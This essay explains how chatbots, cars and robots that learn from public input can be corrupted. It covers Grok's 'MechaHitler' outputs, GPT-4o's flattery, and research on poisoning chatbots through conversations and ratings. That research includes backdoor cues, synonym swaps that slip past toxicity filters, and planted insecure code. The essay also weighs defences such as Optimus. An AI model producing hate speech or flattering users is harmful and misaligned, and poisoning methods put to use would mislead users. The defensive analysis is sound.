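Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, that replies publicly to people on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and gave detailed suggestions for breaking into a user's house and assaulting him. Its behaviour looked very much like Tay's on the same network when it was called Twitter, but xAI attributed it to a quite different cause.

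xAI said that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July it had changed some of the software around the model, which brought back outdated instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the instructions that xAI blamed. One was that Grok should not worry about offending people who are politically correct. Another, about the post Grok was answering, read "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." In a thread full of hate speech, Grok therefore produced more of it. The change was live for 16 hours, so it would have ended at about 3 p.m. on 8 July. xAI then disabled the bot temporarily and removed the instructions.

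In an August letter to members of Congress, which Jewish Insider obtained, xAI's head of legal affairs wrote that the company had not altered the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). She attributed the fault to the software that connected Grok to X. If she is right, users influenced Grok only through the text it received as input, and that influence ended when xAI removed the instructions.

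xAI's explanation is self-serving, as Microsoft's was, but more specific. xAI says it identified the lines through ablations, which means removing parts of a system and observing what changes. If the same model behaves properly without a line and badly with it, the line is at least part of the cause. Microsoft never published anything comparable about Tay.

Two problems remain with xAI's account. First, the Daily Dot mentions strange Grok posts from as early as 5 July, two days before the change. Other instructions may explain these posts. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July holiday weekend xAI had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, an instruction separate from the ones xAI later blamed. Second, Musk initially said that Grok had been too compliant and too easy to manipulate. Soon afterwards, according to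 News From The States, he wrote that his team had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

Musk's remark and the letter could both be true, although they seem to conflict. The letter says that the weights had not changed that week. Musk seems to mean that they already contained a lot of bad material from training. An instruction to match the tone of an extremist post can't produce fluent antisemitism in a model that has never encountered any. Czopek notes that Grok trained partly on posts from X, so the public may also have influenced it through training, months earlier and without anyone intending it. However, nobody has traced particular posts to particular replies.

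Members of Congress cited Grok's explanation to users that Musk's recent changes had "dialed down the woke filters". This evidence deserves less attention than it got, because a chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is generated text like the rest of its output. Grok also had instructions to be engaging, which makes its explanation even less reliable.

There's no published sign that users coordinated, though somebody may well have baited the bot deliberately. A probably fake account under the name Cindy Steinberg prompted one of the worst exchanges by apparently celebrating the deaths of children in a flood. As the replies attracted attention, more people joined in and posted other examples.

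A week later, the incident affected a newer model, Grok 4. When people asked for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web and found the viral jokes about "MechaHitler". xAI acknowledged this in a statement of 15 July, which the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. The company responded by changing the prompts. The offensive text had spread from the bot to the public and returned through web search, without any training. Deleting the original posts would not have been enough, because the search could also find screenshots, jokes and news stories about them.

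### No confirmed case of a campaign changing the weights

Grok appears twice in the table because the two problems used different routes.

| Case | Route | Did users coordinate? | Did weights change? | Duration | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimSimi (Ireland, 2017) | Stored replies that users had written | No sign of it, and one user was enough | No sign of it | Unknown | Developer suspended the service in Ireland |
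| Lee Luda (2020–21) | Private messages, as training data and stored replies; users' prompts then drew out bad ones | They shared methods online | Only before launch, on the company's account | About 20 days | Scatter Lab suspended the bot and said it would discard the model |
| GPT-4o (April 2025) | Ratings as a reward signal | No sign of it | Yes | Five or six days | OpenAI changed the prompt, then restored the old version |
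| Grok on X (July 2025) | Posts in the thread, plus instructions to match their tone | One probable bait account, then a crowd | No, according to xAI | 16 hours | xAI disabled the bot and removed the instructions |
| Grok 4's "surname" (July 2025) | Retrieval from the web | No sign of it | No sign of it | Unknown | xAI changed the prompts |

None of these cases shows coordinated users changing a deployed model's weights. GPT-4o's weights changed without a coordinated campaign, and the people who shared tricks for Luda had no demonstrated effect on its weights. Tay isn't a clear example either, because the public evidence that it learned from its attackers is too weak.

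This does not prove that training on public input is safe. If developers' defences explained the result, we would expect to hear of campaigns that had tried and failed. Developers do work on such defences. For example, researchers studied how to ignore trolls when training on conversations with BlenderBot 3. But the GPT-4o update passed its tests, which gives some reason to doubt that developers would catch a deliberate campaign. Such a campaign would look different from millions of sincere ratings, though, and might be easier to catch.

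Secrecy better explains part of the count of zero, which covers only cases that became visible and that a developer or regulator then explained. Outsiders noticed that GPT-4o had become too flattering, but they know that user ratings contributed only because OpenAI chose to tell them. If a coordinated group had supplied some of those ratings, only the company could have found out, and it might not have looked. An attacker who wanted a backdoor would also try to hide the change, so there may be other cases.

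The design of recent chatbots probably matters more. Someone who wants an embarrassing screenshot can get one in minutes by baiting a bot that reads public posts. Trying to influence the next version through training could take weeks, and the attacker would have no way of knowing whether it had worked. Most trolls have little reason to try this while baiting still works. People with a lasting financial motive have more reason to try, as the spammers who tried to retrain Gmail's filter showed. Some design changes also shorten the wait. Cursor, a code editor, retrains rapidly on its users' behaviour.

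Chatbots can also carry information between conversations in a memory, which is stored text that the model reads later. OpenAI found that memory made GPT-4o's flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. When each user has a separate memory, a hostile user mostly worsens the responses they get themselves. If many users could write to one shared memory, a single person could, without changing the model's weights, plant text for everyone else to receive, as SimSimi's users did.

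## How much hostile input it takes to change a retrained chatbot

The simplest system that learns from its users keeps a running average. Imagine a bot with one adjustable number, $\theta$, which sets how rude its replies are. After each message, the bot moves $\theta$ a small step towards the rudeness of that message, $x$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_t + \eta\,x_t$$

The learning rate, $\eta$, sets how much the newest message counts. Suppose $\theta$ has settled at the level of ordinary users when $k$ hostile messages arrive in a row, each ruder than usual by an amount $\Delta$. Every hostile message closes a fraction $\eta$ of the remaining gap, so by the end $\theta$ has moved by

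$$\left[1-(1-\eta)^k\right]\Delta$$

With $\eta = 0.001$ and $k = 700$, that is about half of $\Delta$. A bot that handled a hundred messages a minute, roughly Tay's posting rate, would get halfway to its attackers' level of rudeness in seven minutes.

Now suppose the developer stores the same 700 messages and averages them with a million ordinary ones. The mean moves by 700/1,000,700 of $\Delta$, or about 0.07%, roughly 700 times less than before.

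Retraining in batches protects a chatbot when there is enough ordinary data to dilute the hostile messages, and the delay itself adds no protection. A running average with $\eta = 0.001$ mostly reflects the last thousand or so messages, so a burst of 700 hostile ones moves it by about half of $\Delta$. A developer who waited a month and then trained on 700 hostile messages and 700 ordinary ones would also move the mean by half of $\Delta$. The running average has the advantage of recovering as ordinary messages arrive. Another 700 would undo about half of the damage, whereas hostile messages in a stored dataset count again at every retraining until someone removes them.

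### Why a million ordinary conversations may not help

A neural network doesn't learn a single average. It learns what to say in each context, and the training objective described earlier pushes a flexible enough model towards the mix of replies that it saw in that context. If a context occurs in $n$ ordinary examples and $h$ hostile ones, the share that matters is

$$\frac{h}{h+n}$$

and all the ordinary conversations about other things drop out. Suppose the 700 hostile messages all follow an unusual word that comes up in only 70 of the million ordinary conversations. Then 700 of the 770 examples of how to respond to that word are hostile, or 91%, although they are still only 0.07% of the data. If ordinary users never use the word, the hostile examples have no competition at all. A pupil whose name only a bully had taught to SimSimi was in much the same position.

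Real networks fall between learning one average for everything and learning a separate average for each context. Contexts share weights, so training on one also changes the network's responses in similar ones. A chatbot also starts with behavior learned in earlier training, which a few examples may not override. Experiments are needed to find out how much hostile input is enough to change it.

### Hostile users in a retraining loop

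In 2023, Weeks and colleagues built a small setup for dialogue-based learning and attacked two chatbots in it. They had trained the first, DD-BART, a language model with 140 million weights, on everyday conversations from websites for learners of English. The second was a version of Meta's BlenderBot with 400 million weights, which Meta had tuned on conversations that emphasised traits such as empathy and knowledge. Both are tiny by current standards, so the exact percentages are mostly of historical interest, but the pattern is still useful.

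Each victim chatbot took part in 24,000 ten-turn conversations. Other chatbots played the ordinary users, because hiring people for this many conversations would have been very expensive and ethically doubtful. Removing the victim's own lines left 120,000 training examples, and each of five training runs used a random half of them.

The attacker was a program that posed as a user, because the developer trains on the user's side of the conversation. In some tests the program sent abusive tweets at random, and in others a second chatbot wrote insults that fit the conversation. The injection rate is the share of conversations in which the attacker placed at least one toxic message. A rate of 1% is about 240 conversations.

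After retraining, Weeks and colleagues gave each bot 1,000 polite and 1,000 toxic contexts per run and used a classifier to count toxic replies. The classifier missed about a third of the toxic text in its own test, so the true rates were probably higher. These are the results for insults that fitted the conversation:

| Injection rate | DD-BART, polite context | DD-BART, toxic context | BlenderBot, polite context | BlenderBot, toxic context |
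|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.6% | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 37.8% | 2.7% | 24.4% |
| 30% | 22.0% | 60.5% | 7.6% | 40.1% |
| 40% | 35.4% | 66.5% | 8.7% | 42.9% |

Replies to polite contexts were hard to corrupt. When 1% of the conversations were hostile, DD-BART replied abusively to about one in 800 polite contexts, but to almost one in ten toxic ones. This fits the argument about contexts. The simulated ordinary users were polite, so they supplied thousands of examples of how to continue a polite chat, while the attacker presumably supplied most of the examples of how to continue after an insult.

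A bot that is abusive mainly in response to toxic input may still abuse users who aren't hostile. For example, someone might paste in a cruel message they received and ask for advice.

At an injection rate of 30%, random tweets made DD-BART toxic in only 1.5% of its replies to polite contexts, compared with 22% for insults that fitted the conversation. At 1%, though, random tweets worked slightly better than those insults after toxic contexts, making 13.8% of replies toxic, compared with 9.6%.

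For a service with a million ordinary conversations in its training data, an injection rate of 10% would mean about 111,000 hostile ones, and 1% would mean about 10,000. An automated attacker could produce that many, although the volume might attract attention. A developer who trained on raw conversations might also get a good deal of toxicity without any campaign. In the BlenderBot 3 sample, crowdworkers judged about 13% of human turns rude or inappropriate, although much of that was probably milder than the text in this experiment.

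It's also unclear whether to extrapolate from the share of hostile conversations or from their number. Weeks and colleagues kept the amount of training data fixed, so the two always rose together. If the number matters, a few hundred conversations might do similar damage to a much larger service, but if the share matters, the attacker would need thousands.

### Backdoors were harder to plant

Weeks and colleagues also tried to plant backdoors, using a single word as the cue. The attacker's program sent a harmless message containing the cue, let the bot reply, and then sent an insult, so that training would link the cue to the insult.

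Earlier researchers had planted backdoors in programs that sort text into categories, and these worked more than 99% of the time at an injection rate of 10%. At that rate, DD-BART responded to the cue with abuse only 75% of the time. This fell to 49% at an injection rate of 5% and to 0.1% at 1%. BlenderBot responded to the cue with abuse at most about 8% of the time, and this fell to 2% as the attacker injected more, for no obvious reason.

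Backdoors were harder to plant than the argument about rare contexts implies. The cue words were rare, so ordinary data offered little to counteract the attacker's examples. But the cue was one word in an otherwise polite conversation, and both bots had already been trained on plenty of polite conversation. Weeks and colleagues suggest much the same reason for BlenderBot's resistance. A rare cue seems to help the attacker only once the model has seen enough examples to distinguish it from the surrounding text.

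When the attacker used insults that resembled each other, the backdoor in BlenderBot worked 71% of the time at an injection rate of 10%, and more than 99% of the time at 30%. But the similarity also makes the attack easier to catch, since a developer can search the training data for repeated phrases.

### Filters against an attacker who adapts

The obvious defence is to remove toxic examples before training. Weeks and colleagues tested this with their own classifier and with Perspective, Google's content-moderation service. They also tested a multi-level filter, which checks the bot's candidate replies as well as the training data. A fourth method keeps toxic examples but labels them as toxic, so that the developer can later set the model to produce non-toxic replies. All the tests used an injection rate of 30%.

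The attacker then adapted, using a program to replace words in each insult with synonyms until a publicly available classifier no longer flagged it. The attacker had no access to the developer's own filter and hoped that insults the public classifier missed would get past that filter too. The table gives the share of toxic replies from DD-BART.

| Defence | Toxic context, ordinary attacker | Toxic context, adaptive attacker | Backdoor cue, ordinary attacker | Backdoor cue, adaptive attacker |
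|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 56.8% | 89.6% | 61.6% |
| Own classifier, before training | 5.9% | 36.7% | 0.02% | 46.6% |
| Perspective, before training | 10.9% | 31.0% | 0.7% | 38.7% |
| Multi-level filter | 5.4% | 18.2% | 0% | 13.4% |
| Labels on toxic examples | 6.6% | 33.5% | 0% | 47.5% |

The results for the ordinary attacker overstate how well the filters that used the researchers' own classifier work. The attacker's chatbot used the same classifier to choose its most toxic insults, so the filter, as expected, caught about 97% of them. When Weeks and colleagues trained a filter on a single category of toxic language, it caught 70% of the attack on DD-BART and 60% of the attack on BlenderBot. Perspective caught only 17% at its recommended setting, so the researchers had to use a much stricter setting to get the results in the table.

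Even the 97% filter left some toxicity, and the earlier results suggest why. At an injection rate of 30%, removing 97% of the hostile examples leaves them as roughly 1% of the data. Without a filter, a 1% injection rate had produced abuse in 9.6% of replies after toxic contexts but in only 0.1% of replies to a backdoor cue. The filter therefore left too few hostile examples for the backdoor to work, but enough for the general attack.

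Synonyms did not defeat every filter. In the backdoor attack on BlenderBot, only 16.5% of the altered insults got past the developer's classifier. The backdoor worked 97% of the time without a defence, but all the filters cut this to below 4%. An attacker who practises on a substitute filter can't be sure how well the attack will work against the real one.

Weeks and colleagues looked only at conversations and did not model the accounts behind them. A company can also try to identify hostile users, an option the developer in these tests did not have.

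### Replacing hostile replies instead of deleting them

Largely the same Virginia Tech group later built a stronger defence. Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimus*, start from the assumption that any toxicity classifier will miss a good deal. Their method has three steps:

1. A classifier flags toxic examples in the training data.
2. The developer keeps the context of each flagged example but replaces the toxic reply with a harmless one, then trains on the result.
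3. The developer trains the model again on pairs of replies to the same context, so that it learns to prefer the replacement to the toxic original.

The classifier was Llama 2 Chat, a Meta model with safety training, which was asked whether it would be safe to continue each conversation. It caught more than 80% of the toxic examples, while Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service caught between 52% and 64%.

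Under the formula for competition within a context, replacing hostile examples should work better than deleting them. If all the examples in a context are hostile and a classifier catches 80% of them, deleting those leaves the other 20% as the only examples of how to reply in that context, so the hostile share is still 100%. Replacing them with harmless replies lowers the hostile share to 20%.

The last step uses a technique called direct preference optimisation. For a context $x$, a harmless reply $y_h$ and a toxic reply $y_t$, training raises

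$$\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_h \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this step. The fractions measure how much more or less likely each reply has become since then. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the copy. Training pushes the model to make the harmless reply more likely relative to the toxic one than it was in the copy.

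Cheruvu and colleagues tested the method on a version of Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion weights. When 30% of its training examples were offensive, the model gave toxic replies in 50.8% of the contexts that came from the offensive data, compared with 8.8% after clean training. Its earlier safety training evidently gave it little protection. Deleting the flagged examples cut the rate to 28.2%, replacing them with empathetic replies cut it to 7.1%, and adding the preference training cut it to 1.2%.

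Almost a third of the training data was toxic, but even without a defence the model rarely gave toxic replies in ordinary contexts. This is a clear example of a model showing a behaviour only in the contexts where it learned it. A developer who tested the model only on pleasant conversation would have seen nothing wrong.

Cheruvu and colleagues also repeated the adaptive attacks from 2023 on DD-BART. With the multi-level filter, the bot was abusive in 18.1% of replies to toxic contexts and 15.6% of replies to the backdoor cue. With the new defence, Optimus, those rates fell to 0.64% and 0.04%, but the attackers in this test had designed their insults to get past an older kind of filter. In other tests, attackers targeted Optimus itself. The most successful one knew which model wrote the replacement replies and tricked it into writing toxic ones in about a tenth of cases. The retrained chatbot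 then gave toxic replies 17.3% of the time, not far above the 13.1% after clean training on that kind of material.

According to the paper's abstract, Optimus mitigates toxicity even with classifiers whose ability to detect it has dropped by up to 85%. The results fully support this for only two of the three kinds of subtle toxicity tested. For the most common kind, in which the bot agrees with something offensive, a classifier that caught only 15% of the examples left a toxic reply rate of 46%. Without the defence, it would have been around 60%.

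The defence also takes more computing than ordinary training. On a dataset of 22,000 examples, the whole process took about four hours on two high-end processors, compared with a little over one hour. A company could easily afford this. A more serious limit is that the method needs a classifier that can recognise the problem, and a toxicity classifier would miss a false statement in polite language.

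### Changing a model with ratings alone

Hillel and colleagues tested attacks through user feedback, in which the attacker can only write prompts and rate the answers. Their targets included false statements. The attacker looks for prompts that sometimes produce the desired answer and gives it a thumbs-up when it appears. The prompts need to work only some of the time because the attacker can't rate an answer that the model never gives, and there is little to reinforce if the model always gives it.

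The researchers mostly used Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights, and checked some results on another model of the same size. The training method learns from individual ratings. No real users took part. The researchers created the hostile feedback themselves, rated it as an attacker would, and mixed it with a public dataset that represented feedback from other users.

To find an upper limit, Hillel and colleagues tested an attacker with more power than any user. They wrote false answers directly into the training data, as 200 of its 2,000 examples. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of open-ended answers. This shows that training on ratings can change what a model presents as fact as well as its tone, but the test didn't measure what someone with an ordinary account could do.

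Using only prompts and ratings, and again controlling 10% of 2,000 examples, the attacker tried to convince the model that an invented animal was real. The model chose the false statement 5% of the time before the attack, 51% after a simple version and 65% after a better one. Each question had two options, so guessing would produce 50%. The simple attack therefore seems to have made the model unsure rather than convinced, and even the better one produced only a mild preference for the false statement.

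The attack was much less effective when the model had to answer in its own words, as chatbots normally do. Hillel and colleagues tried datasets of up to 5,000 examples, with up to 40% of them hostile, and for invented animals and fake financial news the model went back to its earlier answers. In a preliminary test, 5,000 of 10,000 examples were hostile, a larger share of a company's feedback than any outsider is likely to supply, and the model repeated the falsehood in 16% of answers.

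This is probably because the model can learn when to say something as well as what to say. That helps someone planting a backdoor, but this attacker needs behavior learned from contrived prompts to carry over to ordinary questions. With fewer examples, the behavior was mostly limited to the contrived prompts.

Insecure code was easier to plant. After an attack with just 200 hostile examples, the model wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows than accept a new fact that conflicts with its knowledge. The flawed code was a familiar pattern and worked apart from the security risk, so the model only had to change its preference. This is probably the most worrying result in the paper, because users may not notice such a flaw. A developer who relied on a short test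 of general knowledge would not notice either, because the model's score on one hardly changed in any of these attacks.

Some of the results depend on the training method. Hillel and colleagues repeated the attack on facts with direct preference optimisation, the technique that Optimus uses as a defence. They describe the effects as comparable, but they report 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers, far below 51% or 65%. They also found that GPT-5, a much larger commercial model, produced the attacker's chosen statement in 43% of trials when prompted in this way. This shows only that the first step of the attack works on such a model, because they had no way to retrain GPT-5 on the ratings.

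The fake financial news tested whether the number of hostile examples or their share matters more. Souly, Rando and colleagues concluded in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that the success of poisoning depends on the number of malicious examples, not their share of the training data. Hillel and colleagues found the same pattern in ratings: 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the fake news in 73% of multiple-choice questions, up from 34% before any attack.

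They suggest that the hostile examples all push the weights in the same direction, while ordinary feedback is mostly about other things and so doesn't counteract them. They didn't test this directly, but it fits the arithmetic of contexts, in which only ordinary examples about the same subject offset the attacker's. It also implies that a developer who wants to protect a particular subject should collect good examples about it, because more data in general will do little.

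This matters for a company with very many users, because one person can't supply a tenth of its feedback but could easily supply a few hundred ratings. Each rating takes seconds and needs no equipment, unlike staging a scene on a public road. However, Hillel and colleagues diluted the hostile examples only to about one in a hundred, and ChatGPT's feedback could dilute them thousands of times further. A commercial developer might also discard most ratings before training, or combine them with other reward signals, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Nobody has publicly tested whether a hundred coordinated ratings would still change a chatbot under those conditions.

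## How robots and vehicles learn from field experience

The attackers in the chatbot experiments could influence the chatbots directly because the developer trained on their words or ratings. A stranger who meets a car or a robot supplies neither. The stranger's influence on what the machines learn depends on whose recordings the developer collects, where the right answer for each recording comes from, and how soon the results reach the machines.

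### What leaves the car

By default, a Tesla processes its camera data on board. According to Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice*, the company receives recordings for fleet learning only from owners who consent to data sharing, and owners can change that choice at any time on the car's touchscreen. A stranger can therefore affect this part of Tesla's training data only by appearing in front of a consenting owner's car. Outsiders don't know how many owners have consented.

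Most of the data from a drive probably never leaves the car. Tesla says that a fleet-learning clip may take up several megabytes, enough for a short compressed video, so some rule has to choose which moments to upload. An obvious rule is to upload when the software would have acted differently from the human driver. The software can check for this in shadow mode, running in the background while a person drives. A prankster who brakes for no reason might well cause such a mismatch. *Tesla FSD Production Deployment*, an unofficial compilation, places shadow mode and on-board filtering early in Tesla's loop, though its details should be treated with some caution.

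comma.ai is more open. The company sells a device that runs openpilot, its open-source driver-assistance software, in ordinary cars. By default, openpilot uploads driving data to the company's servers, and comma.ai trains on it. Another unofficial compilation, *comma.ai openpilot*, counts more than 20,000 active devices and about 2.24 million segments of training data in October 2025, up from 437,000 that August. If a segment is about a minute of driving, the larger figure is roughly 37,000 hours. Anyone with the device and a compatible car can contribute, including someone who drives badly on purpose, although comma.ai may well discard such driving before training.

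Waymo owns its taxis and runs them without a driver, so customers can't teach the software by demonstrating how to drive. Passengers and people on the street can still create situations that the cars record. Waymo uses an AI critic to help decide which of those situations matter. Outsiders don't know how much of the fleet's footage Waymo keeps.

### Where the right answer comes from

To train a network to recognise objects in video, the developer needs labels that mark what was in each scene and where. Software can produce many of these automatically because it can use later frames to label earlier ones. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van two seconds into a clip, the software can mark the pedestrian's probable position in the earlier frames, when only the van was visible. It can also use a much larger model than would fit in the car. In the unofficial account of Tesla's loop, people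 review only the cases that the software escalates.

A staged event can be misleading even when this kind of labelling is correct. The software may mislabel a mannequin placed at a kerb as a person, but if a real person pretends to step into the road, "pedestrian" is the correct label, and the developer gets an accurate record of a misleading scene.

The policy also needs to learn what to do. Tesla says in *Article 39*, which presents data for its European approval case, that its network learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". Imitation uses the same objective as a chatbot's training on replies, with the scene as the context and the human driver's action as the response. A prankster supplies only the scene. If the driver behind brakes smoothly and leaves more room, Tesla gets a good example of how to handle pranksters. A stranger could teach the network a bad habit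 this way, such as stopping for no reason at a particular junction, only by getting real drivers to do it.

A Tesla owner who shares data can choose both the scene and how to drive in it, like the chatbot users whose replies became examples for the chatbot to imitate. The words "high quality" imply that Tesla selects which driving to imitate, but outsiders don't know how it judges quality.

### Practice in a simulator

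A policy trained only to copy human drivers makes small errors, which take it to positions that careful humans rarely get into, such as slightly too close to the kerb. The recordings it learns from contain few examples of how to recover, so the errors grow. The developer can fix this by letting the policy practise, which is much safer in a simulator than on a road.

*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes how comma.ai trains a driving policy on real drives inside a simulator, where the policy's actions determine which images it receives next. The team built two simulators. The simpler one reprojects recorded images to show roughly what the camera would have seen from a slightly different position. The other is a world model, a network that generates the next video frames.

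The recording still constrains the generated video. In the examples in the companion blog post, also called *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, the world model receives frames from earlier and later in the drive and generates a path between them. If the later frames show a car that has changed lanes, the generated frames complete the lane change, and if they show a green light, the light turns green. The human driver's choices can therefore shape what the policy practises, even though nobody drove the simulated path.

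The policy in such a system might practise in a staged scene, and the world model might learn from that scene how traffic behaves. A few odd recordings among tens of thousands of hours would probably have little effect on the world model in ordinary traffic, for the same reason that hostile examples had little effect on chatbots in polite contexts. They could have more effect in rare situations.

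### From the new model to the road

comma.ai first shipped a policy trained with its world model in *openpilot 0.10*. For *openpilot 0.11* it used the learned simulator to fix a specific problem, which was that earlier models were slow to settle on a speed on an empty highway. The developers tested this by starting the simulation at different speeds and watching where the model ended up.

Comma.ai merged the new model into openpilot's nightly version on 19 January 2026. Nightly users get the newest software before the general release. The unofficial compilation dates that release to March. Unless comma.ai changed the model in between, nothing a car recorded after mid-January could have influenced the version most users received about two months later. The compilation dates the three previous releases to August, October and December 2025, so a new version arrived every two or three months.

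comma.ai also looked at how nightly users behaved. They now preferred Experimental mode, in which the network also controls the car's speed, to the older cruise control. This is useful evidence that the new model is pleasant to drive with, but weaker evidence that it's safe. OpenAI's trial users had also seemed to like the flattering version of GPT-4o.

A software release may not reach every car. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite* reports that Tesla began sending v14.3 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its driver-assistance system, to cars with its HW4 computer. Cars with older computers evidently ran different software, so an error learned from field data in one version, or its correction, might not reach the whole fleet. Outsiders don't know how long Tesla or Waymo takes to go from recording an event to releasing software trained on it.

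### A robot that learns from its own attempts

Car companies can draw on an enormous supply of ordinary human driving. Robot companies have no equivalent supply of people controlling robot arms, so they pay operators to demonstrate tasks such as folding laundry by remote control. The robot learns a starting policy from these demonstrations. An operator can then watch the robot work and take over when it's about to fail, and the robot learns from these corrections. It also learns from its own attempts, after a person has marked each one as a success or a failure.

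Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, combine all three sources. They work at Physical Intelligence, a company that develops general-purpose robot models. Their method has to work out which actions in an attempt were good, although the only label may be a verdict on the attempt as a whole. It does this with a second network, the value function, which learns to predict how the rest of an attempt will go. Each step costs 1 point and a failure costs a large number of points, so for an attempt that is going to succeed, the value $V$ is minus the number of steps remaining. The advantage of an action is the difference between what happened and what the value function expected:

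$$A_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $r$ is the score for each step, $o$ is what the robot senses, and $N$ is the number of steps over which the method measures progress. Suppose the value function predicts 100 more steps when the robot picks up a sleeve, and 50 steps later it predicts only 30 more. The advantage is −50 − 30 + 100 = 20, because the robot is now on course to finish 20 steps sooner than first predicted. The method labels an action "Advantage: positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The policy trains on both kinds of action, with the label as part of its input. When the robot is in use, the policy always gets the positive label, so it tends to produce the kind of action that went well.

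This method is more selective than copying everything. If a stranger makes the robot fail by moving the shirt, the failed attempt still goes into the data, but the value function will tend to rate the actions before the failure as bad. But somebody could still teach the robot to avoid a good action by making it fail whenever it tried that action.

Amin and colleagues make an exception for operators' corrections, labeling every action in them as positive regardless of the value function's estimate. They say this is reasonable if experts always give good corrections, and with trained staff it mostly is. But a company that let customers correct their own robots this way would give them direct control over which actions the robots learn to copy.

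The robots learned from surprisingly little data. In each round of training, the researchers collected 300 attempts on four robots for folding T-shirts and shorts, and 600 unaided attempts plus 360 with corrections for assembling boxes. Another test aimed to stop the robot from folding a shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time, with no corrections or new demonstrations. The developers wanted that change, but it also shows that a few hundred attempts per round can be enough to alter a specific habit when nearly all of them involve that habit.

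Physical Intelligence retrains the model periodically. Each round starts from the general pretrained model, because this helped to avoid drift over several rounds. It also makes mistakes easier to undo, since a developer who finds bad attempts in the data can leave them out of the next round, which doesn't reuse the weights they influenced. Each task has its own specialist policy, so an error learned while folding laundry would not spread to the robot that makes espresso.

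### Robot fleets that update within minutes

The Chinese robot maker AgiBot has made this loop much shorter. *SOP* (2026) describes ten two-armed robots that trained one shared policy for three hours. Four restocked groceries, three folded laundry and three assembled boxes. Each robot uploaded every finished attempt and any operator corrections, while a central computer trained continuously. New weights usually reached the robots within seconds or tens of seconds, and each robot switched to them between attempts. By the end, the strongest version succeeded in 94% to 98% of attempts across the three kinds of task.

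Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, extended this to 16 AgiBot robots and eight tasks, including brewing tea and making cocktails. In four hours the robots collected about 60 robot-hours of experience. A finished attempt took a median of 41 seconds to become available for training, and a new model took a median of 38 seconds to reach a robot. Not counting the training itself, one robot's mistake could therefore affect the model used by all the others in under a minute and a half, though a single attempt would normally have a tiny effect.

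This is online learning in practice, although each update draws on a store of attempts rather than a single new one. It is also at least as fast as any learning that anyone has established in Tay.

Speed matters because fresh experience is very useful for training. In one comparison in *SOP*, a further 80 hours of human demonstrations raised a policy's success rate from 58% to 61%, while three hours of the fast loop raised it from 57% to 80%. The new attempts showed the mistakes that the current policy was making, whereas the demonstrations mostly showed things the robots could already do.

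For the same reason, both systems give new data much more weight than its share of the total. Wang and colleagues had 652.5 hours of older data but drew about half of each training batch from the new attempts. When the robots had collected 60 hours, an hour of new experience counted about 11 times as much as an hour of old. After about the first 25 minutes, when there were only about six new hours, it counted more than 100 times as much.

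*SOP* adjusts the mixture for each task according to how badly the model is predicting each kind of data:

$$\omega_{\text{new}} = \frac{e^{\alpha \ell_{\text{new}}}}{e^{\alpha \ell_{\text{new}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{old}}}}$$

Here $\omega_{\text{new}}$ is the share of training examples from new attempts, $\ell$ is the recent average error on each kind of data, and $\alpha$ is a number above 1 that favours the new data. The system keeps $\omega_{\text{new}}$ between 20% and 80%. If the three laundry robots contribute equally, each supplies between about 7% and 27% of the policy's laundry training data. Unusual behaviour tends to increase the error on new data, which raises $\omega_{\text{new}}$.

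A million ordinary conversations can dilute a few hundred hostile ones only if the developer samples them all equally. Developers of fast-learning robot fleets deliberately give up most of that protection by sampling new attempts more heavily. This is reasonable while trained operators supervise every robot, but the same settings would be much riskier if customers or passers-by could influence the new attempts.

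Wang and colleagues' method has some built-in protection because it learns from the outcomes of attempts. When a clumsy action ends in failure, the policy learns that the action was a poor choice. A saboteur would do better to get the system to record a bad attempt as a success. However, the published algorithm sends out the latest policy after a fixed number of training steps, without a release test.

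*OpenBot-Fleet* (2024) describes an earlier robot fleet with wider participation. Seventy-two crowd workers received small robots, supplied their own smartphones, and let the robots learn to find their way around their homes. Learning from this experience raised the shared policy's success rate to 82.5%. The workers were paid participants rather than anonymous strangers, but they controlled both the robots and their surroundings.

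### Ninety-six robots that copy only their successes

The newest system relies even less on human experts. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes an experiment in which 96 AgiBot robots practised packing a phone and its accessories into a box. Operators labelled each attempt as a success or a failure, reset the scene and watched for safety problems, but gave no new demonstrations or corrections. Between 10:37 and 18:30, with an hour's break for lunch, the fleet completed 9,834 attempts. A typical attempt took up 1.58 gigabytes, so the day's data came to about 15 terabytes. Each robot uploads all of its labelled attempts and the selection happens afterwards, so the uploads are far larger than Tesla's clips of several megabytes.

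The policy imitates only the robots' successful attempts. The failures decide which parts of those successes it should study most:

1. When an attempt fails, the system takes up to three seconds of what the robot saw and how its joints were positioned, ending about a third of a second before the attempt stopped.
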